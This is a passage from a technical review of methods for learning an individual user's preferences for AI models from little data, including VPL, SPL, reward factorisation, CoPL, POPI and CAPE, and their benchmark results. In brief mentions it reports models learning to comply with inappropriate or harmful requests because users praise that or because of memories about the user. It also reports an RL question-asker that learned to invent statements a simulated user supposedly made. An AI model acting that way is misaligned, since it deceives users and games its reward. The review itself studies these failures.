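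Users rarely praise answers, and the praise can come from an unusual mix of requests. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests. A system that learned from praise alone could therefore learn to comply with more such requests.

The interface also affects what people reveal. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can noticeably alter the amount and type of behavioural feedback. If complaints double after a developer moves the thumbs-down button, users' tastes probably haven't changed.

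Users also choose what to ask, so their histories are detailed on some subjects and empty on others. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone whose history clearly shows a liking for science fiction but contains no evidence of how they write criticism. The paper stresses that this gap means "under-observation rather than absence". The person has a critical style, but their requests haven't revealed it.

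When a new request depends on a preference that the user's history doesn't show, a system tends to apply the preferences that the history does show. Zhang and colleagues call this over-transfer. For example, a user who has mostly written formal product reviews may get a formal draft of a birthday message. OpenAI avoids one such mistake by design. According to *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a user who selects the "Friendly" style still gets plain code when they ask for code.

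A developer can allow for differences between tasks by learning a separate taste for each, but this divides the user's choices among the tasks. If Meera uses an assistant for code, emails, recipes and advice, detecting a 75% taste in each takes 4 × 29 = 116 choices. Tastes also change over time, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends giving priority to recent feedback. This is sensible but leaves even fewer choices to learn from.

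### What disagreement can and cannot identify

Pooling choices from many people solves the shortage of data but, as Saravanan and colleagues proved, single anonymous votes don't show whether a divided result reflects lasting differences in taste. They also worked out what extra evidence would settle the question, using three numbers to describe people's responses to a pair of answers:

- μ, the average leaning, which runs from −1 if everyone chooses B to +1 if everyone chooses A
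- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people's individual leanings
- α, the share of responses that aren't really choices, because the person is indifferent, can't compare the answers or would rather not say

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference pick at random if the interface has no tie option. Single anonymous votes then reveal only μ, because A's share of the votes is (1 + μ) / 2. The other two numbers can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

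α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose A is the longer answer and wins 60% of the votes, so μ is 0.2. Then α could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96. The table shows four populations that would all produce this result.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
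| 60% of people always pick A, and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, and half pick it 40% of the time | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer should treat these populations differently. If everyone has the same mild preference for longer answers, there is nothing to personalise. If people are firmly divided, personalising length would help a lot. If most people don't care, the developer could give everyone the longer answer without annoying anyone.

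A developer can ask the same people again to tell the populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person gives different answers, is always τ/2. Repeated choices therefore distinguish a shared mild taste from a firm division. They can't distinguish the last two populations in the table, where people contradict themselves equally often. A "no preference" option separates those two, but on its own it can't distinguish the first three. A developer needs both repeated choices and a "no preference" option to find all three numbers.

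The amount of data needed depends on how close the numbers are to the point at which the developer would act differently. For one pair of answers and a margin of 0.13, Saravanan and colleagues' formulas guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence after about 36,300 single votes, 9,100 repeated pairs of votes, or 570 votes with a "no preference" option. These figures are cautious, since their simulations with the same margin reliably reached the right decision with 512 single votes, or at most 64 of either other kind.

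The proof assumes that a person's second choice depends on their lasting taste but not on their first choice, which may not be true of real people. People who remember what they picked may pick it again to be consistent, which would make a passing whim look like a lasting taste. Persistent disagreement may also come from something other than taste, such as two people each sticking to a different interpretation of the prompt.

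## How do methods infer a user's tastes from little data?

From the choices of thousands of other people, a developer can learn which tastes are common, how much people differ, and which tastes tend to go together. The methods below learn something of this kind first, then adjust it to a new user such as Meera using her few choices or answers. They differ mainly in whether they describe a person as a list of numbers that people can't interpret, weights on shared dimensions, a short text, or answers to a few questions.

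### Ten choices about emoji and ten about length

The simplest way to adjust a starting guess is Bayes' rule, which takes a prior (what we believe before seeing the evidence) and shifts it towards the possibilities that make the evidence more probable. For Meera, we can use Fradkin and colleagues' estimates for Arena's voters as the prior. The voters' weights on emoji average 0.10 with a spread of 0.99, and their weights on length average 0.39 with a spread of 0.30. Until Meera chooses something, our uncertainty about her weights equals the spread among voters.

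Suppose she makes ten choices between answers that differ only in whether they contain an emoji, and ten between answers that differ only in length, by one standard deviation. If we treat our remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution with standard deviation τₙ, then

1/τₙ² = 1/τ² + n × p(1 − p)

where τ is the spread we started from, n is the number of choices, and p is the probability that she picks the answer with more of the feature. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, so the choices that reveal most are the ones we can't predict. With p at 50%, ten choices about emoji give 1/0.99² + 2.5 = 3.52, and τₙ is 1/√3.52, or 0.53.

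| Feature | Uncertainty before | After ten choices | Choices needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.99 | 0.53 | 12 |
| Length | 0.30 | 0.27 | 133 |

The first choice about emoji already reduces our uncertainty by about a tenth, which is as much as all ten choices about length achieve.

Our best guess about Meera's tastes also changes. Suppose she picks the answer without emoji eight times out of ten, and the shorter answer eight times out of ten. Her most probable weight on emoji falls from 0.10 to −0.86, and we would now expect her to pick an answer with an emoji only 30% of the time. Her most probable weight on length falls only from 0.39 to 0.10, so we would still expect her to pick the longer answer slightly more often than not, even though she picked the shorter one eight times. Voters who dislike long answers are rare, so the best explanation is that she likes length less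 than most people do and some of her choices were due to chance.

This is why questions about the dimensions that divide users are the most useful. The average is already a fair guess about almost everyone's taste for length, and a few choices can't improve it much. For emoji, the average preference is close to zero, with nearly half of users on either side, so the average is often a wrong guess that a few choices can correct.

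The developer can also make questions about length more informative by offering answers that differ more in length. If the longer answer were nine times the length of the shorter one, instead of three times as assumed here, the developer would learn between three and four times as much from each choice by an average voter.

### A list of numbers

Someone must name the features before doing the calculation above. Poddar and colleagues avoid this step with variational preference learning (VPL), which represents each user by a vector, z, whose numbers have no meaning assigned in advance.

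VPL has an encoder and a decoder. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding. The encoder takes the embeddings from a user's past comparisons, along with the user's choices, and merges them using an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every number in z. These define a range of plausible vectors for the user. The decoder takes one vector from this range and the embedding of a new answer, and outputs a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

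Training adjusts both parts to maximise, on average across users,

log P(the user's choices, given z) − β × (distance of the user's range from the prior)

The prior here is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which stands for a user about whom the system knows nothing. The distance, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over the numbers in z of

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

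This is zero when μ is 0 and s is 1, and about 0.82 when μ is 1 and s is 0.5. Moving the vector away from the prior must therefore improve predictions enough to offset the penalty, which makes the encoder less likely to infer a taste from two or three stray choices. The constant β sets the penalty's weight.

A person's choices don't determine the scale of their rewards, so the decoder can give one user scores between 0 and 1 and another scores between 0 and 100. Training a language model on everyone's rewards together then becomes unstable. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would choose the answer over other answers. This average, in effect a separate Borda count for each user, always lies between 0 and 1.

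On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, an ordinary reward model predicted 49.8% of choices. VPL predicted 74.8% after seeing two to eight of the user's other choices. It still beat the ordinary model when the researchers reversed a quarter of those choices. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, the two models did equally well. In simulated robot tasks, VPL needed half as many questions to reach the same performance when it could pick the most informative comparisons.

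These results come from a favourable setting. The simulated users' past choices came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 for the larger language model, so the encoder could learn what a choice on each pair reveals about a user. An assistant could recreate this setting by giving every new user the same short questionnaire, but not by using comparisons that come up in ordinary use.

### When the vector stops mattering

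VPL can fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained it on easier versions of UltraFeedback-P, on which an ordinary reward model was 62% accurate with two types of user and 57% accurate with four. With four types, VPL underwent posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the user vector and predicts the same choice for everyone. None of the numbers in the vector varied appreciably between users, at any of three values of β and with either of two language models. VPL's accuracy was 57%, the same as the ordinary model's.

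Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the decoder learns to ignore the vector. First, noisy choices about long, varied texts are hard to compress into a few numbers, so the vector is unreliable early in training. Second, the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone, because some answers are better by anyone's standard. Once the decoder ignores the vector, any departure from the prior is penalized without improving predictions, so training pushes the vector back to the prior.

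Reducing the penalty weight, β, doesn't reliably prevent collapse. With two types of user, the vector collapsed at the lowest value of β but stayed active at a value ten times higher. An active vector doesn't guarantee better predictions either, since VPL's accuracy with two types was about 62% whether or not the vector had collapsed.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, had found signs of the same failure by splitting the test pairs according to whether two types of user agreed. On pairs where both types preferred the same answer, an ordinary reward model was right 74.5% of the time and VPL 72.7%. On pairs where they disagreed, the figures were 49.9% and 50.3%. Overall accuracy was about 61%, but VPL's accuracy was close to chance on the pairs that require personalisation.

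VPL does not always collapse. In Poddar and colleagues' runs with four types of user, it reached 61.5% accuracy, against 53.5% for an ordinary model. They had removed the pairs on which all types agreed, so the decoder had less to gain from ignoring the user, and they used a fixed pool of questions. Real datasets contain many pairs that everyone judges alike, which makes them closer to the conditions in which VPL collapsed.

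### A user with every choice reversed

Kim and Kim found their remedy by comparing collapsed runs with successful ones. For each user, they invented another who saw the same pairs and made the opposite choice every time. In successful runs, the encoder flipped the signs of the mean vector for the invented user, so that 0.6 became −0.6, and kept the standard deviations the same. In collapsed runs, it gave both users the same mean vector and standard deviations.

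Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes this mirror image a goal of training. It adds the penalty

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where μ and μ′ are the mean vectors of the real and reversed users, ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances, and η sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If the encoder pays no attention to the choices and gives both users the same vector, the term for the means is 1. If the vectors are opposites, it is 0. A vector of zeros scores ½, so the collapsed solution is no longer free. The reversed users also cost nothing to collect.

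SPL also passes the vector through a series of reversible transformations, so that the distribution of plausible vectors can have several peaks instead of a single bell shape. These transformations separate the information that flips when the choices are reversed from the information that doesn't. SPL also gives the vector more influence on the reward when the evidence about the user is strong.

The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted with the larger language model, which has eight billion parameters.

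| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

SPL's vector stayed active in every run, and training took less than 2% longer. The gain was substantial with four types of user, at about five points, but small with two types, at one point, even though people who care only about helpfulness should be easy to tell apart from people who care only about honesty.

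Some of the mirror-image users are unlikely to exist. If Meera always chooses the accurate answer, her mirror image always chooses the inaccurate one, and the encoder has to reserve part of the vector for a taste that nobody has. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for these datasets, since SPL never predicted choices less accurately than VPL. It could matter more with real people, who agree about many things.

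### Shared dimensions with personal weights

Reward factorisation makes a stronger assumption, that people differ only in how much weight they give to a few shared dimensions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward as

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u)φ₁(x, y) + w₂(u)φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J(u)φ_J(x, y)

One neural network computes the base reward functions φ for everyone, and each user has their own weights w. PersonalLLM also simulates users by weighting base rewards, but it uses existing reward models for these, while this method has to learn them from people's choices.

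The training data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each cell records which answer the user chose. The method fits weights and base rewards that together reproduce the table. This is harder than ordinary training because both are unknown. Doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and training can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that account for most of a table, and penalise large weights. Without either step, results varied more between runs.

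After that, to add a new user, the system keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only J weights by logistic regression. More base rewards can describe people in finer detail but require more choices to estimate. With 40 choices per user, using more than six base rewards brought little benefit.

The system picks its questions using the same arithmetic as the emoji example, extended to several weights at once. In place of 1/τₙ² it has a matrix

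H = Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ + βI

where φ is now the list of differences between the two answers' base rewards, the sum covers the comparisons so far, and βI plays the part of the prior. From H, the system finds the combination of weights about which it is least certain, then generates two answers that differ as much as possible in that respect. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Part of the benefit comes from writing new answers to suit the question, which an assistant that only logs ordinary conversations can't do.

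Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which the system learned their weights, and then 15 more between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version personalised for them. They chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base rewards came entirely from simulated users, so dimensions such as formality and conciseness evidently carried over to real people. But the volunteers compared each personalised answer only with the ordinary answer it was made from. If answers personalised for other volunteers would also have beaten the ordinary one, some of the 67% is due to better writing rather than personalisation.

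The method's main weakness is that several people must judge the same pair to fill in the table. No two PRISM participants judged the same pair, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply 50 users' preferences for each prompt. Community Alignment suits the method better because many annotators judged the same answers.

A model with a few weights can also be too simple to capture some users' tastes, though this matters less when the user has made few choices. In tests on simulated users, factorisation and VPL did about equally well after five choices, and factorisation did better only after ten.

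### Borrowing from similar users

Recommender systems have long handled sparse data with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people who liked the same things. CoPL, a method from Choi and colleagues, applies this to answers. It builds a network that connects each user to the answers they chose with one kind of link and to the answers they rejected with another. Every user and answer starts with a random vector. In each round, CoPL updates each user's vector using the vectors of the answers they judged, and each answer's vector using the vectors of the users who judged it. After a few rounds, two users who never saw the same pair of answers can end up with similar vectors because a chain of other users connects them.

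A language model then scores new answers. Its core parameters are the same for everyone, but the user's vector selects one of eight small add-on modules, so different tastes don't require opposite changes to the same parameters.

CoPL estimates a new user's tastes without further training. It finds existing users who chose some of the same answers, calculates how probable each of them would have been to make the new user's choices, and averages their vectors, giving more weight to users with higher probabilities. Suppose the new user has made eight choices, and one neighbour's tastes give each choice a probability of 70% while another's give each 50%. The probabilities of all eight choices together are 0.7⁸ = 0.058 and 0.5⁸ = 0.004, so at CoPL's simplest setting the first neighbour gets 94% of the weight. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to existing users instead of possible values of a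 weight.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on UltraFeedback-P with 10,000 simulated users. With four types of user and 16 choices from each new user, CoPL correctly predicted 61.6% of the new users' other choices, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary reward model and 54.0% for VPL. It matched an "oracle" that was given each user's type and had a separate reward model for each type. Fitting a vector to the new user's own 16 choices gave 59.2%, less than CoPL achieved by using data from neighbouring users.

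The network's vectors alone predicted 90% of a user's choices on pairs that other users had judged but that user hadn't. Accuracy fell to about 62% when the language model had to score answers that nobody had judged. CoPL had largely identified each user's type, but was less accurate at recognising the quality that such a user likes in an unfamiliar text. Choi and colleagues think larger language models would help, since theirs had at most seven billion parameters.

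Collaborative methods need similar users, and simulated data supplies them in unrealistic numbers. With four types, each new user had about 2,500 perfect matches. A real person may have none, and may resemble one neighbour in humour and another in politics. Zhang and colleagues try to solve this in CoPersona by borrowing one facet at a time. They group users by their writing, have a language model name the facets that distinguish the groups, and summarise each user separately on every facet. Each summary carries a label for how much evidence supports it, from "none" to "strong". The user's vector for a facet then combines

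γ × (the user's own vector) + (1 − γ) × (the average of the neighbours' vectors)

where γ rises with the strength of the evidence. The science-fiction fan whose critical style is unknown would borrow one from people who resemble them in other ways.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, which consists of Amazon reviews, 97% of users in the books category and all users in film and television had gaps of this kind, with strong evidence missing on at least one facet. CoPersona's task was to write a review as a particular user would. It scored 0.395 for books on a measure of word overlap with the real review, compared with 0.362 for the best earlier method. Showing the model the user's most recent reviews instead of the most relevant ones raised the score to 0.406. These scores measure how well a system imitates a user's writing, which may differ from what the user wants to read, since someone who writes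 blunt reviews may still want a gentle assistant.

### A written summary

A user vector works only with the model trained to use it, and the user can't check it. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the user in words. One language model summarizes the user's preferences from a few of their choices, and another uses that summary to answer the user's prompts.

Any language model can write such a summary, but nothing ensures that the summary helps. POPI trains the summariser by reinforcement learning. For each user, it samples eight summaries and checks each against a comparison the user has made. A summary earns a higher reward the more it raises the probability that the answering model would produce the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one. The reward is the negative of the loss

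−log σ(β[g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

where g(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which the summary changes the probability of answer y. Training then makes the better summaries in each group of eight more likely. Nobody has to label a summary as good or bad.

The table shows how often a model's personalised answers beat its ordinary ones on the datasets that Singh and colleagues built. GPT-4o judged the answers with access to the simulated user's true preferences.

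| What the answering model received | ELIX | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's example choices in full | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| A summary by the summariser before training | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| A POPI summary | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| A POPI summary, after training the answering model too | 64% | 88% | 70% |

Putting a user's past choices in the prompt helped little and made results worse on Roleplay, perhaps because those choices concerned unrelated subjects. On ELIX, the example choices took up 3,175 tokens, the untrained summary 536 and the POPI summary 53. POPI's gain comes from the content of its summaries rather than their length, since an untrained summary of 79 tokens did no better than the 536-token one. For a simulated child, POPI's summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", while the untrained summaries were much the same for everyone.

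Because the summaries are ordinary text, Chen and colleagues could give them to eight other models without retraining. Averaged over the eight models, personalised answers won 71% of comparisons on ELIX, 80% on Reviews and 53% on Roleplay. Claude Sonnet 4's personalised answers won only 38% on Roleplay, so the summaries made its answers worse on that dataset.

Roleplay is harder partly because there is more to learn about each user. ELIX has five educational levels, and a summary only has to identify the right one. Roleplay has 1,500 personas, but the summariser was given eight comparisons per user, which can distinguish at most 256 people. No summariser could work out from those comparisons that someone writes about van life and worries about fast food.

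The results on AlignX are similar. With POPI's summaries of a user's past choices or comments, the unmodified answering model was 50% to 51% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Training the answering model raised accuracy to between 52% and 55%, but the same training with the raw choices or comments instead of summaries reached 56% and 57%. The summariser learns what to keep by working with an answering model that hasn't yet been trained, so it may leave out details that the trained model could have used.

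Training the two models in alternation might fix this, but it can leave the summaries useful only to the model trained alongside them. When Chen and colleagues tried it on ELIX with a smaller model, the summaries grew from about 220 tokens to more than 2,000, and they won only 17% of comparisons when given to an untrained answering model. Keeping the summary portable therefore means giving up some accuracy.

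Another advantage of a readable summary is that Meera could open it, find the line about her disliking emoji, and delete it. But the summary may also reveal things about her, and an assistant that relies on another company's model would send it to that company in plain text.

### Asking the user

The remaining option is to ask the user. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a cold start, when the system has no history for the user, and point out that it can recur when a familiar user brings a new kind of task. Their example is a question about treating lower back pain, for which a physical therapist wants anatomical detail and a patient wants plain instructions, though neither is likely to mention this unprompted.

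Asking users useful questions about their preferences is difficult. Bose and colleagues cite a test in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse answer than not asking. One reason is that most questions are about things the user doesn't care about. In Bose and colleagues' version of the test, each task has 15 criteria on which users might have a preference, such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples, but a typical user cares about only two to four.

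Their method, CAPE, learns from other people's complete profiles how preferences go together. In one version it sorts people into types. After each reply it updates the probability of every type by Bayes' rule:

P(type, given the replies so far) ∝ P(latest reply, given the type) × P(type, given the earlier replies)

The new probabilities also change CAPE's predictions for criteria it hasn't asked about. In Bose and colleagues' illustration, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formality, so CAPE asks about formal definitions next, while a user who likes a conversational tone gets a question about humour. The version they tested replaces the types with a linear regression of about 12,000 parameters. It chooses each question either by how uncertain the reply is or by how much the reply should reveal about the user's whole profile. Both rules favour criteria on which users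 disagree, and the second also favours criteria that predict other tastes.

After five questions, CAPE passes its predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer. A score of 0 means the answer suits the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suits them as well as one written with full knowledge of their preferences. The scores are averages over medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning tasks.

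| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| The average preferences of other users | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning system is an eight-billion-parameter language model that learned by trial and error to ask questions. It receives a score only at the end of a conversation, which makes it hard to determine which question helped. There are also 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order. The system tended to settle on a fixed list, and on the mathematical tasks it asked every user the same questions regardless of their replies. CAPE, by contrast, changed its next question in 39% to 62% of the cases where two users had given different replies.

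CAPE beats reinforcement learning by 12 points, but using the average preferences of other people, without asking the user anything, comes within about five points of CAPE (middle row of the table). Asking five questions closes roughly a fifth of the gap between knowing the population's average preferences and knowing the user's own. Most of that improvement comes from the learned correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed them, extra questions barely improved on the average. Choosing questions cleverly rather than at random saved about one question per user.

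People can't always say what they want, which is a reason to infer their tastes from choices. CAPE partly avoids this problem because it never needs a full account from the user and can predict preferences the user hasn't mentioned. But every user in the test was simulated, with fixed preferences and consistent replies. When the simulated user was more talkative, the reinforcement learning system learned to make up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

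### Where the prior comes from

CAPE also needs complete profiles from many people before it can ask its first good question, and a developer with a new product has none. A language model could supply a prior by estimating how much people differ on each dimension and which preferences go together. This would cost almost nothing, and the system could replace the estimates with real data as users arrive.

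The estimates may be too narrow, since the people simulated by language models in Wang's study varied less than real people. The system would then give Meera's own choices too little weight, as it does when it stereotypes her by country, though further choices would gradually correct this. A narrow prior can also lead the system to ask the wrong questions. For example, if the prior treats everyone as feeling the same way about emoji, the system will expect to learn little by asking about them.

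Wrong correlations are harder to correct. If the language model predicts that people who want formal answers also want long ones, the system will give Meera long answers based only on her preference for formality. Its questions to her may never cover length, because it already predicts her answer with high confidence. A developer can guard against this by occasionally including a question whose answer the system predicts confidently, and checking how often the prediction is wrong.

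## Does a method that works on one dataset work on another?

The developers of these methods mostly chose their own tests, so we can't tell from CAPE's score on medical questions and SPL's score on UltraFeedback-P which would serve Meera better. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets and measures how much a personalised method could gain on each.

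Two of the three datasets have simulated users, six from P-SOUPS and eight from PersonalLLM. Each PersonalLLM user makes the choices a single reward model would make. The third dataset, Reddit TL;DR, contains real people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had judged the most pairs.

### How much room there is

| | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
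|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which any user disagrees with the others | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Items on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often the majority's choice matches a given user's | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Whether users would choose the same way again | Always | Unknown | Always |

The first two rows measure disagreement between users. PersonalLLM scores high on one and low on the other because most of its disagreements involve only one or two users out of eight. The number of users also affects measured disagreement. If each TL;DR annotator disagreed with the consensus independently and equally often, eight such annotators would disagree on about 66% of items, not 49%.

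The third row covers minority users, whom Dong and colleagues define as those who agree with the majority's choice less than half the time. One user in PersonalLLM is a clear example, agreeing with the majority only 33% of the time. The last row covers whether each user's choices are consistent. Simulated users are consistent by construction, but nobody asked the TL;DR annotators to judge the same pair twice.

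Dong and colleagues use these measures to calculate the room for personalisation. The lower limit is a pooled reward model's accuracy, and the upper limit is the users' own consistency, since no method can reliably predict choices that people wouldn't repeat. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model is 49% accurate and the upper limit is 100%, which leaves 51 points, compared with 26 on PersonalLLM.

TL;DR is harder to classify because the definition could give it as much room for personalization as PersonalLLM, even though knowing the individual could add only a few points to a good pooled model. The pooled model gets 64%, and Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%. But a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time, so most of the pooled model's errors come from mispredicting what readers in general like.

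### Eight methods on three datasets

The next table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted with the largest training set.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward model (shared, with a learned vector for each user) | 86 | 68 | 88 |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Group preference optimization (GPO), which learns to read a user's example choices | 51 | 59 | 81 |
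| VPL | 62 | 64 | 74 |
| Shared reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| Pooled reward model | 49 | 64 | 74 |
| Existing reward model, not trained on the dataset | 51 | 65 | 62 |
| Language model shown three of the user's past choices | 48 | 49 | 51 |

The personalised reward model scored highest on every dataset, but it beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Personalising helped most where users disagreed most sharply. Dong and colleagues report a difference of up to 36 points between methods, which corresponds to the gap on P-SOUPS between the personalised model and the one that receives only the user's ID.

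The methods below first place rank differently on different datasets. GPO was third on PersonalLLM but no better than guessing on P-SOUPS. Separate reward models did very well with simulated users but slightly worse than the pooled model with real ones. The amount of data also matters. With 1,000 training comparisons from P-SOUPS, separate models predicted 74% of choices, while the personalised reward model predicted 55%.

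The method with the best average accuracy can also do poorly for some users. In a breakdown of PersonalLLM by user, the pooled model correctly predicted 35% of the minority user's choices, the personalised reward model 57% and a separate model 71%. GPO reached 81% for this user but fell below 50% for two others. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

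To test a cold start, Dong and colleagues gave the methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new PersonalLLM users.

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training on the new user's choices | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate model trained on the full dataset gets 85%, so GPO almost matched it with 30 comparisons. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes only from PersonalLLM. On P-SOUPS, GPO learned nothing useful from 50,000 comparisons, so we can't assume it would adapt to new users there.

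### The cost to safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on people's preferences can make it worse at other things. Dong and colleagues retrained a reward model on each dataset. The model already did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores good answers above bad ones. They report losses of up to 20% after personalisation and call this a "personalization tax". The averages below compare separate models for each user with a pooled model trained on the same data.

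| Training data | Safety, separate models | Safety, pooled model | Reasoning, separate models | Reasoning, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |

The pooled model lost more than the separate models in every case. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from training on these datasets rather than from treating users differently. P-SOUPS may damage the pooled model so much because its users disagree on nearly every item, which makes the pooled labels close to random.

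Personalising only when it is useful can limit the damage. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on the simulated preferences of 50 famous people, with a description of the person in the prompt. Leaving out the description at test time could reduce the losses on unrelated tasks. Personalisation can also make assistants less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that assistants with harmless memories of a user complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memory, especially when the memories were detailed.

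### Contested choices by real people

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, built from Arena and PRISM, to test methods on real users. The researchers kept users with at least five comparisons, then had GPT-4o-mini select prompts to which different people might want different answers, and finally kept only pairs on which five language models acting as judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 Arena users with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM participants with a median of 22.

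"Contested" here means that models disagreed about a pair. Usually only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows whether people would disagree about it too. The models may have split because the pair involves taste, or because neither answer was clearly better.

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice and keeps the guesses that help to predict the user's other choices. It then writes a description of the user and adds a few informative past choices. Descriptions written by the largest model matched what the PRISM participant had said they wanted 56% of the time, only somewhat more often than they matched the wishes of a randomly chosen participant (about 47%).

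The best 2026 results on PersonalRewardBench come from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Their model writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria for each request, then scores the answers against the list. They also reran earlier methods on the same eight-billion-parameter base model.

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, with no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
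| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helps a language model that has not been trained on preference data to judge which response a user would prefer. But a reward model trained on all users' pooled choices, which gets no information about the individual user, outperforms that judge, GPO and VPL. It had more training data, because it could also use choices from users who had made too few for personalisation. Adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model makes little difference, and in Ryan and colleagues' own tests the gains were within the margin of error.

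P-GenRM's improvement over the pooled model is larger, at 8.7 points on Arena and 4.8 on PRISM. Some of this could come from reasoning about the answers and averaging many scores, which would help even without personalisation. But the user's own history also seems to matter, because accuracy dropped to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM when P-GenRM scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users.

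It is hard to say how good P-GenRM's 68.1% is, because nobody asked the participants to judge the same pairs again. If they would reverse many of their choices on another day, P-GenRM may already be close to the highest score a model could get.

### Scoring answers without seeing the user

The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also records each user's earlier questions and what they wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. In one example, the criteria include communicating with a supervisor, so the preferred answer encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the other gives narrowly technical advice.

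Human raters gave both the preferred and the rejected answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the rejected ones scored up to 0.7 points lower out of 5. On the user's own criteria, the preferred answers averaged almost 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation.

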